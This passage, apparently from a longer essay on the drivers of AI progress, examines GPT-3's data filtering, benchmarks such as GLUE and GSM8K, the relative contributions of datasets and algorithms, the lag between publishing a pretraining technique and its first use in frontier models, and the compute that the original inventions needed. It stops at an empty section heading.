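GPT-3 needed more text than Reddit's links could supply. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, went back to Common Crawl and reduced 45 TB of compressed text, from crawls between 2016 and 2019, to 570 GB. They trained a simple classifier to tell good text, represented by WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, from unfiltered web pages. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1. The program then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution and kept the page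 if the number was greater than 1 − s, which works out to

P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)^9

A page with a score of 1 is always kept. The chance of being kept is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and about 0.2% at 0. Random selection kept a few pages unlike anything in the model collections. Removing near-duplicates then shrank the datasets by another 10% on average.

Brown and colleagues also gave the sources they trusted more weight than their size would suggest:

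| Source | Tokens | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText, expanded | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books, first collection | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books, second collection | 55 billion | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

The expanded WebText made up less than 4% of the tokens but more than a fifth of what GPT-3 trained on.

### Raw text and clean text

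The ready date of GPT-2 depends on whether its prerequisite was raw text or WebText. If it was raw text, the ready date is June 2017, when the transformer appeared, because the pages were already on the web by then. The residual delay is then 20 months. If the prerequisite was WebText, almost no delay remains, but that means OpenAI was waiting for a dataset it was building itself, with methods that outsiders soon reproduced.

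It makes more sense to count this kind of cleaning as part of building the model. ImageNet was different because labelling it was far too large a job for Krizhevsky to do as a side task. WebText was quick to build because Reddit's users had already sorted the links by voting on them, over many years and for their own reasons. Researchers could not have sped up that voting.

GPT-3's filter used WebText as an example of good text, so one dataset helped produce the next. WebText was a soft prerequisite, since Wikipedia and books could also have served as examples. Google instead used fixed rules to filter C4, the 2019 dataset that DeepMind later used to check its scaling law. These rules cut one Common Crawl snapshot from 1.4 trillion English tokens to 156 billion.

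### How benchmarks make a gain visible

A method can work for years but go unnoticed if nobody has a convincing way to compare it with the alternatives. The textbook chapter *Datasets* gives the example of matrix factorization, which predicts how much a viewer will like a film by describing each viewer and each film with a short list of numbers. Researchers proposed it for film recommendations in 1998, but few people realised that it beat the usual methods until the Netflix Prize. The contest began in 2006 and offered a million dollars and a public ranking based on 100 million film ratings.

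Benchmarks can also attract funding and speed up research. In the mid-1980s, when many agencies were reluctant to pay for AI, Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research agency, was able to fund speech recognition research by scoring every group on the same recordings. Some researchers objected to being tested twice a year, but *Datasets* reports that they were later testing themselves every hour.

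A poorly chosen benchmark can hide a method's advantage. In the 1990s, support vector machines did about as well as neural networks at recognising handwritten digits, which was one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks. The advantage of neural networks became clear on ImageNet's much harder images.

*GLUE* gave language models a shared benchmark, roughly as ImageNet had done for image recognition. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it from nine existing tests of English, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. They kept some of the answers private and averaged the results into a single score. Several tasks had little training data, one only 634 examples, so a model that had learned about language elsewhere would have an advantage. The researchers expected models without such knowledge to become uncompetitive.

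GLUE, which averages scores over nine tasks, appeared in April 2018. The first GPT soon scored 72.8 on it, compared with a previous best of 68.9. The averaging mattered because on one of the smallest tasks, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, GPT got only 56% right and an older LSTM system got 61.7%. A researcher using that task alone would have concluded that pretraining a transformer made results worse.

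Google's BERT, another pretrained transformer, raised the GLUE score to 80.2. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that by July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 scored by non-expert humans. GLUE had been useful for only about fifteen months, and they replaced it with harder tasks. High scores also overstated what the models could do. On separate examples that tested specific points of grammar and logic, models scored 0.42, while people scored 0.80. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the field had nevertheless come to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress.

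Progress is hard to measure on a benchmark that is too difficult. Suppose a new method raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 60% to 75%. On 1,000 four-step problems, the number of correct solutions rises from about 130 to 316. On 1,000 twenty-step problems, it rises from zero to about three, which could easily be luck. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues thought MATH, an existing set of competition problems, was too hard to measure progress accurately, so they paid people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 easier school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021).

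Choosing among many solutions with a verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. When a model with 6 billion parameters had to answer without writing out its steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Neither effect would have been visible on a test where every model scored close to zero.

GSM8K also made a bad forecast easy to check. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend for ordinary training and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% using a 1.3-billion-parameter model together with a verifier. The small model had learned from problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5, a much more capable model, so better training data accounts for much of the difference.

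Web corpora create a problem for benchmarks because the training text may contain the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's data, but a bug left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they dropped several benchmarks from their results.

A particular benchmark is rarely a hard prerequisite, since a large enough gain will show up on more than one test. A good benchmark mainly shortens the time a working idea is ignored, perhaps by eight years in the case of matrix factorization.

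### Wissner-Gross's six cases

In his essay for Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that datasets, rather than algorithms, may have been what held AI back. His evidence is six famous results:

| Result | Algorithm | Gap in years | Dataset | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles, 1991 | 3 |
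| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 2005 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 8.6 million documents, 2010 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet, 2010 | 4 |
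| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2013 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The averages match the ones he gives, but they depend heavily on the dates he chose. He dates each algorithm from an early version, even when the winning system relied on much later changes. GoogLeNet followed AlexNet by two years, and DeepMind published its deep-network version of Q-learning in December 2013. If those two later versions are used as the starting points instead, the average gap for algorithms falls to 10.8 years.

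He does the opposite with datasets, dating them late. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, although Wikipedia, one of the main sources, opened in 2001. He counts Google's web text as new, although the company had been indexing the web since 1998. He dates ImageNet to 2010, although it first appeared in 2009. Using the earlier dates raises the average gap for datasets to 5.5 years. The gap for algorithms is then only twice as long, instead of nearly seven times.

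The alternative dates are not clearly better than his. Google's 1998 index was far smaller than the collection it used in 2005, and size may have been what mattered. But if reasonable choices of date can shrink the ratio this much, six cases can't establish that data was usually the limit.

The essay also leaves hardware out of the comparison. IBM built special chess chips for Deep Blue, and GoogLeNet followed the success of AlexNet, which had depended on graphics processors. If the comparison included a column for hardware, some of the gaps in it might be as short as those for data. A short gap can also arise simply because people tend to build a dataset when they think a problem is nearly ready to be solved. A list of famous successes also leaves out all the datasets that led to nothing.

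His argument fits image recognition well, since ImageNet was probably the last prerequisite to arrive, but it fits attention and the transformer poorly because translation data was available years before either.

Wissner-Gross also suggested that the algorithms and hardware for writing long fiction or passing standardised exams might already exist, with only the right datasets missing. The systems that later did these things used far more compute and the transformer, which did not exist at the time.

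### New data sources or new ideas

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, a reprint of a 2025 essay by Jack Morris, goes further by linking each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that researchers were using at scale for the first time. Deep networks let researchers train on ImageNet, transformers on web text, RLHF on people's judgements, and reasoning models on results from programs that check answers. Morris argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s, and that without the transformer, researchers might have used LSTMs or something else and learned much the same from the web.

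Three of his four data sources were available well before the corresponding breakthroughs. Programs could check arithmetic and run code decades before o1, and companies could hire labellers online before ImageNet. Researchers could not make much use of either until they had a base model that sometimes produced a good answer, so in those cases they had been missing the model rather than the data.

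The transformer's first success is the clearest example of an advance that did not depend on new data. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on translations from the WMT 2014 contest, and it beat recurrent networks trained on the same data. Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs were worse than transformers at predicting words late in a passage, so the choice of network affected how much a model learned from the same text.

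Morris's main evidence is an attempt to build a rival to BERT without a transformer. After about a year of adjustments, the new design performed about as well as the original on the same data, and he infers that any dataset sets an upper limit on what a model can learn. There must be some limit, but two designs reaching the same score doesn't show that either has reached it. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues kept the text fixed and allowed unlimited computation. Simply adding parameters or repeating the text led to overfitting. But larger models kept improving when the researchers raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, to 30 times the usual setting. Models trained the usual way had therefore been learning less from the data than they could.

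### Crossing recipes with corpora

A weaker version of Morris's view has more support. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may explain most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment that separates the effects of data from those of algorithms.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one openly published model recipe (the network design and training method) and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, the public copy of WebText, to UltraFineWeb. They then trained old recipes on new corpora and vice versa, using five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they varied the model size to find the best split between parameters and text. All runs used the same tokenizer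 and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

The models could not be compared by loss, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. They were compared instead on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Each improvement was expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given score. If training on the 2019 corpus takes 12 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a score that training on a newer corpus reaches with 10^17 FLOP, the gain is 12.

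| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus only | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Recipe only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The total in the last row is the yearly figure compounded over six years. Better data therefore saved more than three times as much compute as better recipes.

Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus, adding one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 should multiply to about 44, and the measured total is only a third of that. The gains may overlap when measured in compute, or noise may have distorted the totals, since each combination had only one training run.

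The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources including medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English prose. A benchmark of programming problems might have reversed the ranking. Patel and Han also warn that the recipe gains are more uncertain than their error bars indicate, because they could tune each recipe only to a limited extent.

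Scale is a more serious limitation. The largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Small models have little capacity for useless text, so careful filtering helps them most. A large model can absorb more, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it without repeating the same pages dozens of times. Some recipe improvements, however, save more compute as scale grows.

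Patel and Han also argue that much recipe work was mainly meant to make larger runs possible, not to save compute. As models and clusters grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become impossibly slow. Researchers developed new ways to arrange normalization, calculate attention and divide work among parts of a network largely to solve these problems. These problems rarely arise in a run of 10^19 FLOP, so the figure of 3.7 leaves out most of the benefit of this work.

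Even so, the twelvefold gain is good evidence that better data came mainly from improved ways of choosing pages, since most of the corpora were different selections from the same Common Crawl. These methods are themselves ideas, not the kind of new source Morris has in mind. GPT-3's filter favoured pages that resembled WebText. Newer filters are designed to predict which pages will make a model perform better.

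Developing such a filter means proposing a rule, training a model on the pages it selects and measuring the result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automated researchers could do much of this work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so more experiments need more compute but no more text. But filtering can only select the best of what people have already written, and Forethought expects progress to slow once AI systems need better data than that.

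## How long published techniques take to reach frontier systems

A technique such as a better data filter does nothing for frontier systems until a developer trains one with it. Its adoption lag is the time from publication to that first use, and it usually takes longer still to spread to most large models. RMSNorm, for example, is a simplified form of layer normalization that Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich published in October 2019. DeepMind used it in Gopher, announced in December 2021. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models from after 2023 use it. (Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.)

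### Thirteen techniques and their lags

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pretraining techniques used in the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He dates each technique but doesn't say which large model used it first. The table below takes most of its publication dates from his list and adds some newer techniques. A "large model" here is one that was among the best in the world, or among the best open-weight models, when it came out. Models introduced in the same paper as the technique don't count.

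| Technique | What it does | Published | First documented large model | Lag in months | Same company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Runs only a few of many subnetworks for each token | January 2017 | GLaM, December 2021 | 59 | Yes |
| RMSNorm | Rescales a layer's values without subtracting their mean | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 | No |
| SwiGLU | Lets one set of values control another in feed-forward layers | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 | Yes |
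| Rotary position encoding | Rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | February 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 | No |
| Chinchilla rule | Grows the model and its training text in equal proportion | March 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 | No |
| FlashAttention | Calculates exact attention with less memory traffic | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 | No |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares keys and values among several heads | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | No |
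| DeepSeekMoE | Uses many small experts and keeps some always active | January 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 4 | Yes |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 | No |
| Loss-free load balancing | Spreads tokens among experts without changing the main training goal | August 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 4 | Yes |
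| Muon | Updates each weight matrix as a whole | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 | No |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Replaces most full attention with a fixed-size memory | October 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 9 | Yes |
| mHC | Widens residual connections while keeping signals stable | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 4 | Yes |

The median lag is nine months, and the middle seven lags run from 4 to 14 months. The mean is 14 months, mostly because mixture of experts took almost five years. Counting that technique from 1991, when the idea first appeared, raises the mean to about 38 months but leaves the median unchanged.

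Most of the techniques in a large model are older than these lags suggest. By Barnett's dates, the 17 techniques he lists for DeepSeek-V3 had a median age of 28 months when the model came out. The 24 he lists for Llama 3 had a median age of 40 months when its largest version came out in July 2024. Developers combine a few recent techniques with many already tested in earlier models.

### Mixture of experts

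In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters without more computation per token. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for each token.

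Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991 to divide a task among small, specialised networks. Computers could easily run all the networks on every example, so skipping some would have saved little time. Skipping matters when running the full network takes too much computation, and few people had that problem before graphics processors made large networks practical.

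In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google placed a layer of up to thousands of expert networks between LSTM layers and ran only a few of them for each token. The first transformer beat the resulting translation system five months later.

Sparse routing runs inefficiently on graphics processors. If a card processes 1,024 tokens at once and the router picks 2 of 64 experts for each token, an expert receives 32 tokens on average, so the card uses each expert weight it loads about 32 times instead of 1,024. The usual remedy is to spread the experts over many cards and pool the tokens, but then each token must be sent to the cards that hold its experts and back, which requires fast connections and specialised software.

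Training can also go wrong because an expert that gets more tokens learns faster, which makes the router favour it even more, and the others may end up with almost no tokens. Developers first dealt with this by penalising uneven routing, but the penalty interfered with training the model to predict text. DeepSeek's 2024 method instead adjusts a small bonus for each expert. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

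In a January 2021 paper on Switch Transformer, Google researchers attributed the slow adoption of mixture of experts to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training. That December, Google described GLaM, a 1.2-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that outperformed GPT-3 on average across 29 tasks. Meta still chose a standard dense design for Llama 3 in 2024 to keep training stable. It switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, four months after the release of DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model of the same kind.

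By 2026 nearly all large open-weight models used a mixture of experts. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, includes dozens of models from late April to November 2026, and every one with more than 33 billion parameters uses the technique.

For most of the years from 1991 to 2017, neural networks were too small to need mixture of experts. After that, the obstacles were mainly software and stability, and developers are still working on the software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a program that sends tokens between accelerators while the experts are computing. It runs general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines that don't overlap communication with computation.

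### The Chinchilla rule

Developers could apply the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter by running their existing code with a smaller model and more text. DeepMind had already tested the rule at full scale with Chinchilla. In a study that Epoch AI discusses, the rule and the transformer were the two biggest sources of efficiency gains since the LSTM.

Several large runs were already finished or under way when Hoffmann and colleagues published the rule on 29 March 2022. Less than a week later, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. An international group had started training BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, on 11 March. Changing the model's size would have meant starting again, so the group responded to the rule by adding 25 billion tokens to the planned 341 billion,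 which still left BLOOM with about two tokens per parameter.

Meta's LLaMA followed in February 2023. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. The smallest had 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, or about 143 per parameter. Meta deliberately went past the rule because the rule covers only training costs, and a small model is cheaper to run. Other developers went further, and Meta later trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens.

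OpenAI may have adopted the rule before Meta did. GPT-4's training run lasted about three months and ended in August 2022, so it probably began in May, about a month after DeepMind's paper. OpenAI has never disclosed the model's size or the amount of text it trained on.

### Reasoning training

Other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one:

| Developer | Model | Release | Months after o1-preview |
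| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 |

Reasoning training isn't in the table of 13 techniques because it appeared in a frontier system before anyone had published a detailed account of it. OpenAI announced o1 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. The first detailed account of a comparable model came with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and by then three of the other models were already out.

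The followers didn't need a new base model. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, explains that pretraining takes up a whole data centre for months, and a substantially larger run has to wait years for a new one. But he says developers can improve reasoning in about six months.

OpenAI had also shown that the method worked, which removed much of the doubt that had made its own spending on the project controversial. The short gaps also leave out work done before o1-preview's release in September 2024. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the algorithm it later used for R1, seven months earlier.

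OpenAI took about three years to get from its early work in 2021 to o1. The team already wanted o1 to use tools while reasoning, but this was hard to implement, and McGrew says the feature took six months to reach users in o3.

### The risk of changing a working recipe

A technique that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Muon, an alternative to the Adam training method, evens out the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. Moonshot found that attention scores could grow out of control when it used Muon in larger models. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the company added a way to limit those scores and then trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the loss.

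DeepSeek adopted Muon nine months after Kimi K2 but kept AdamW, a variant of Adam, for a few parts of the model, including the embeddings and the output layer. It also rescaled Muon's updates to reuse settings chosen for AdamW. It left multi-token prediction unchanged from DeepSeek-V3 because it had already worked there.

DeepSeek's mHC technique fixes a problem with hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance published in 2024. Hyper-connections replace a transformer's single residual path with several parallel streams and mix them at each layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If the mixing makes a signal 10% larger at each layer, the signal grows about 335-fold over 61 layers. mHC uses mixing matrices with no negative entries, in which every row and column adds up to one, so the mixing can't amplify the signal overall. The lag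 to DeepSeek-V4 is four months counting from mHC, or about a year and a half counting from the original hyper-connections.

Small experiments can also exaggerate a gain. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested two changes to attention: normalising queries and keys, and adding gates. Their effect on the loss shrank as training grew, but they still helped keep large runs stable. Techniques can interfere with each other too. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) warns that normalising a layer's output can make training diverge unless the model also normalises queries and keys.

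A developer therefore has to test a new technique in its own recipe and at a fairly large scale. Barnett notes that such checks often need much more compute than the original research. Smaller projects risk less by adopting a technique early. GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, used rotary position encoding within months of the technique's publication, almost a year before PaLM.

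### Why the lags mislead

The table includes only techniques that succeeded, so it omits good ideas that nobody has yet tried at scale. One from 2022 already has a lag of at least four years. Including such ideas would raise the median, though nobody knows by how much.

Secrecy can make a lag look longer than it was. Barnett's list includes an October 2023 method for training in 8-bit arithmetic. Of his two models, only DeepSeek-V3 used such arithmetic, and it was released 14 months after the method. But Inflection AI said in November 2023 that it had trained its closed model Inflection-2 in 8-bit arithmetic. Press reports have also described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

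Secrecy can also make a lag look too short when a company develops a technique long before anyone publishes it. McGrew recalls reading academic papers and recognising things that OpenAI had found much earlier. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter model with grouped-query attention two months after the technique was published, which left very little time to test it and train the model. Meta may already have been working on something similar, since the idea of sharing keys and values among all heads dates from 2019.

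For six of the 13 techniques, the company that developed the technique was also the first to use it in a large model. Such a company can start building the model before it publishes the technique and can choose when to publish, which probably explains several of the four-month lags. Companies also tend to cite their own work. Barnett points out that five of the 17 techniques he found for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

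### Whether the lags are shrinking

The four techniques published before 2022 have a median lag of 26 months, compared with 7 months for the nine published since. Part of this difference arises because a technique from 2025 can't yet have a lag of two years.

The number of developers has also grown, which shortens the time to first use even if none of them works faster. Suppose every developer starts a new base model once a year, at a random time, and always uses the latest techniques. With one developer, the average wait for the next run is six months. With five, the first developer starts a run after two months on average, and the last after ten.

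Lags between companies avoid some of these problems. For techniques published from 2022 to 2024 and first used in a large model by another company, the table gives lags of 2 to 11 months. The 2026 models in Raschka's catalogue suggest a similar pace. Seven months after DeepSeek published mHC, the Korean company Motif Technologies used a modified form of it. In August, GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, combined mHC with Kimi Delta Attention, which had been published ten months earlier. In November, Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash used a compressed form of attention that DeepSeek had introduced in April.

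The lags therefore probably fell after about 2021, but there is little sign that they have kept falling. One way developers have found to avoid waiting for the next pretraining run is to modify a model they have already pretrained. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by replacing 24 of Kimi K3's 93 attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, and released it three months after Kimi K3's weights (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

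AI may also shorten the programming work. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, says an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. New forms of attention and mixture of experts both depend on such programs. But Moonshot still took nine months to scale Kimi Delta Attention from a 48-billion-parameter model in October 2025 to one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

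## How much computing power the inventions needed

A technique that takes a lot of compute to test in a frontier system may take little to try for the first time. Researchers may need very different amounts of compute to try an idea, to show that it beats the existing method, and to get a large benefit from it.

### What the original experiments used

Barnett estimated how much compute went into the original research on each of the 36 pretraining techniques he studied. He added up the operations used to train every model in each technique's original paper and recorded the combined peak speed of the processors. The table gives that speed in H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor that can do about 10^15 operations per second.

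| Technique | Year | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which splits training memory across processors | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | not known |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | not known |

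Training all the models in the transformer paper, including the ablations, took only about 12 times as much compute as training the smaller model once. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could repeat all of this training in about three and a half hours.

A quarter of the techniques used negligible FLOP. Almost all of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so a few training steps are enough to check that they work. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One 2021 method for splitting a model across processors required the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

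Among the other techniques, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked how many of the techniques would have been possible under strict limits on computing power. About half used no more compute than GPT-2's training, which took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). About half used hardware no faster than eight H100s. By Barnett's figures, only about a third meet both limits. All eight techniques from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2.

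These totals leave out failed experiments, such as any of the transformer group's "countless" variants that the paper doesn't report. They also leave out the earlier research behind each paper and later tests at larger scale. For example, the Chinchilla figure excludes the training run for Chinchilla itself, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Researchers may use more compute than an invention needs. The forty-run test that could probably have exposed the error in the Kaplan rule would have used less than 3% of the compute in DeepMind's experiments.

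### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It equals C′ / C, where C is the compute used with the new technique and C′ is the compute the old method would need to perform equally well. Patel and Han later used this unit to compare recipes and corpora.

Studies of progress have usually treated this gain as a single number for each technique. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) let it vary with compute. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain increases with compute. A technique with a gain of 2 at 10^18 FLOP might have a gain of 2 or 200 at 10^24 FLOP, and researchers can't tell which from a single small test.

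Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain an earlier estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had analysed more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved every eight or nine months. Over the whole period, this made training about 22,000 times as efficient.

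### Small gains from most changes

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing newer components with older ones. SwiGLU had a gain of 1.17 over the activation function it replaced, and rotary position encoding had a gain of 1.44 over the sine and cosine encoding from 2017. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain among these architectural changes, 1.87, came from normalizing values before each attention or feed-forward block instead of after it.

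Multiplying such gains exaggerates their combined effect. When the group reversed four improvements at once, multiplying their individual effects gave an expected efficiency loss of a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

Even the change from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The group measured this at a loss of 5.3, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, so these were very weak models. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers brought the total gain to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 to explain.

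### Why the transformer's advantage grows

At a stricter loss threshold, which takes more compute to reach, the transformer's gain was 29. To find out how quickly it grows, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. Both learned from C4, the filtered web text, and the group tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards. These curves fit the results:

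L_LSTM = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

L_transformer = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The loss can't fall below 1.9, however much compute is used. Increasing compute tenfold reduces the part of the loss above this floor by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer. To match the transformer's improvement, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times, the compute. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

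A transformer with older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost as high as the modern transformer's. The later refinements therefore made transformers somewhat more efficient but hardly changed how they scale.

Extending the curves puts the transformer's gain at about 77 for the compute budgets of 2017. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the total like this:

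| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to a transformer following the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Two scale-dependent innovations thus account for 88% of the reconstructed progress.

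The group calculated the Chinchilla gain from DeepMind's published formula, without training new models. The gain depends on scale because the two rules recommend similar models at small budgets, so a developer with little compute would have gained almost nothing from the correct rule. The formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and 11 at GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10^23.

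### How reliable the extrapolation is

The LSTM experiments were small because the group had limited access to compute. The runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic in its 2026 review of the evidence, and notes that the gain might grow at a different rate at larger scales.

A slight error in the exponents makes a large difference over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by narrowing and widening the gap between the exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain fell from 3,360 to 485 with the smaller gap and rose to 35,860 with the larger one. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule still made up most of the gain each time, so that result is more certain than any of the totals.

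The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It had only one layer because a second made it worse at these sizes, whereas the LSTMs in Sutskever's translation system had four. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that more thorough tuning could improve how they scale.

The 2017 translation results suggest a smaller advantage for the transformer, of at least 5 or 6 times over the best earlier single networks. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used the same results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times, but it compared the transformer with combinations of several networks, which take far more compute to train than one.

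Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of 3 to 46. The extrapolated 77 is above that range, but it comes from comparing language models rather than translation systems, and the recurrent translation systems already used attention.

### Cheap to invent, costly to recognise

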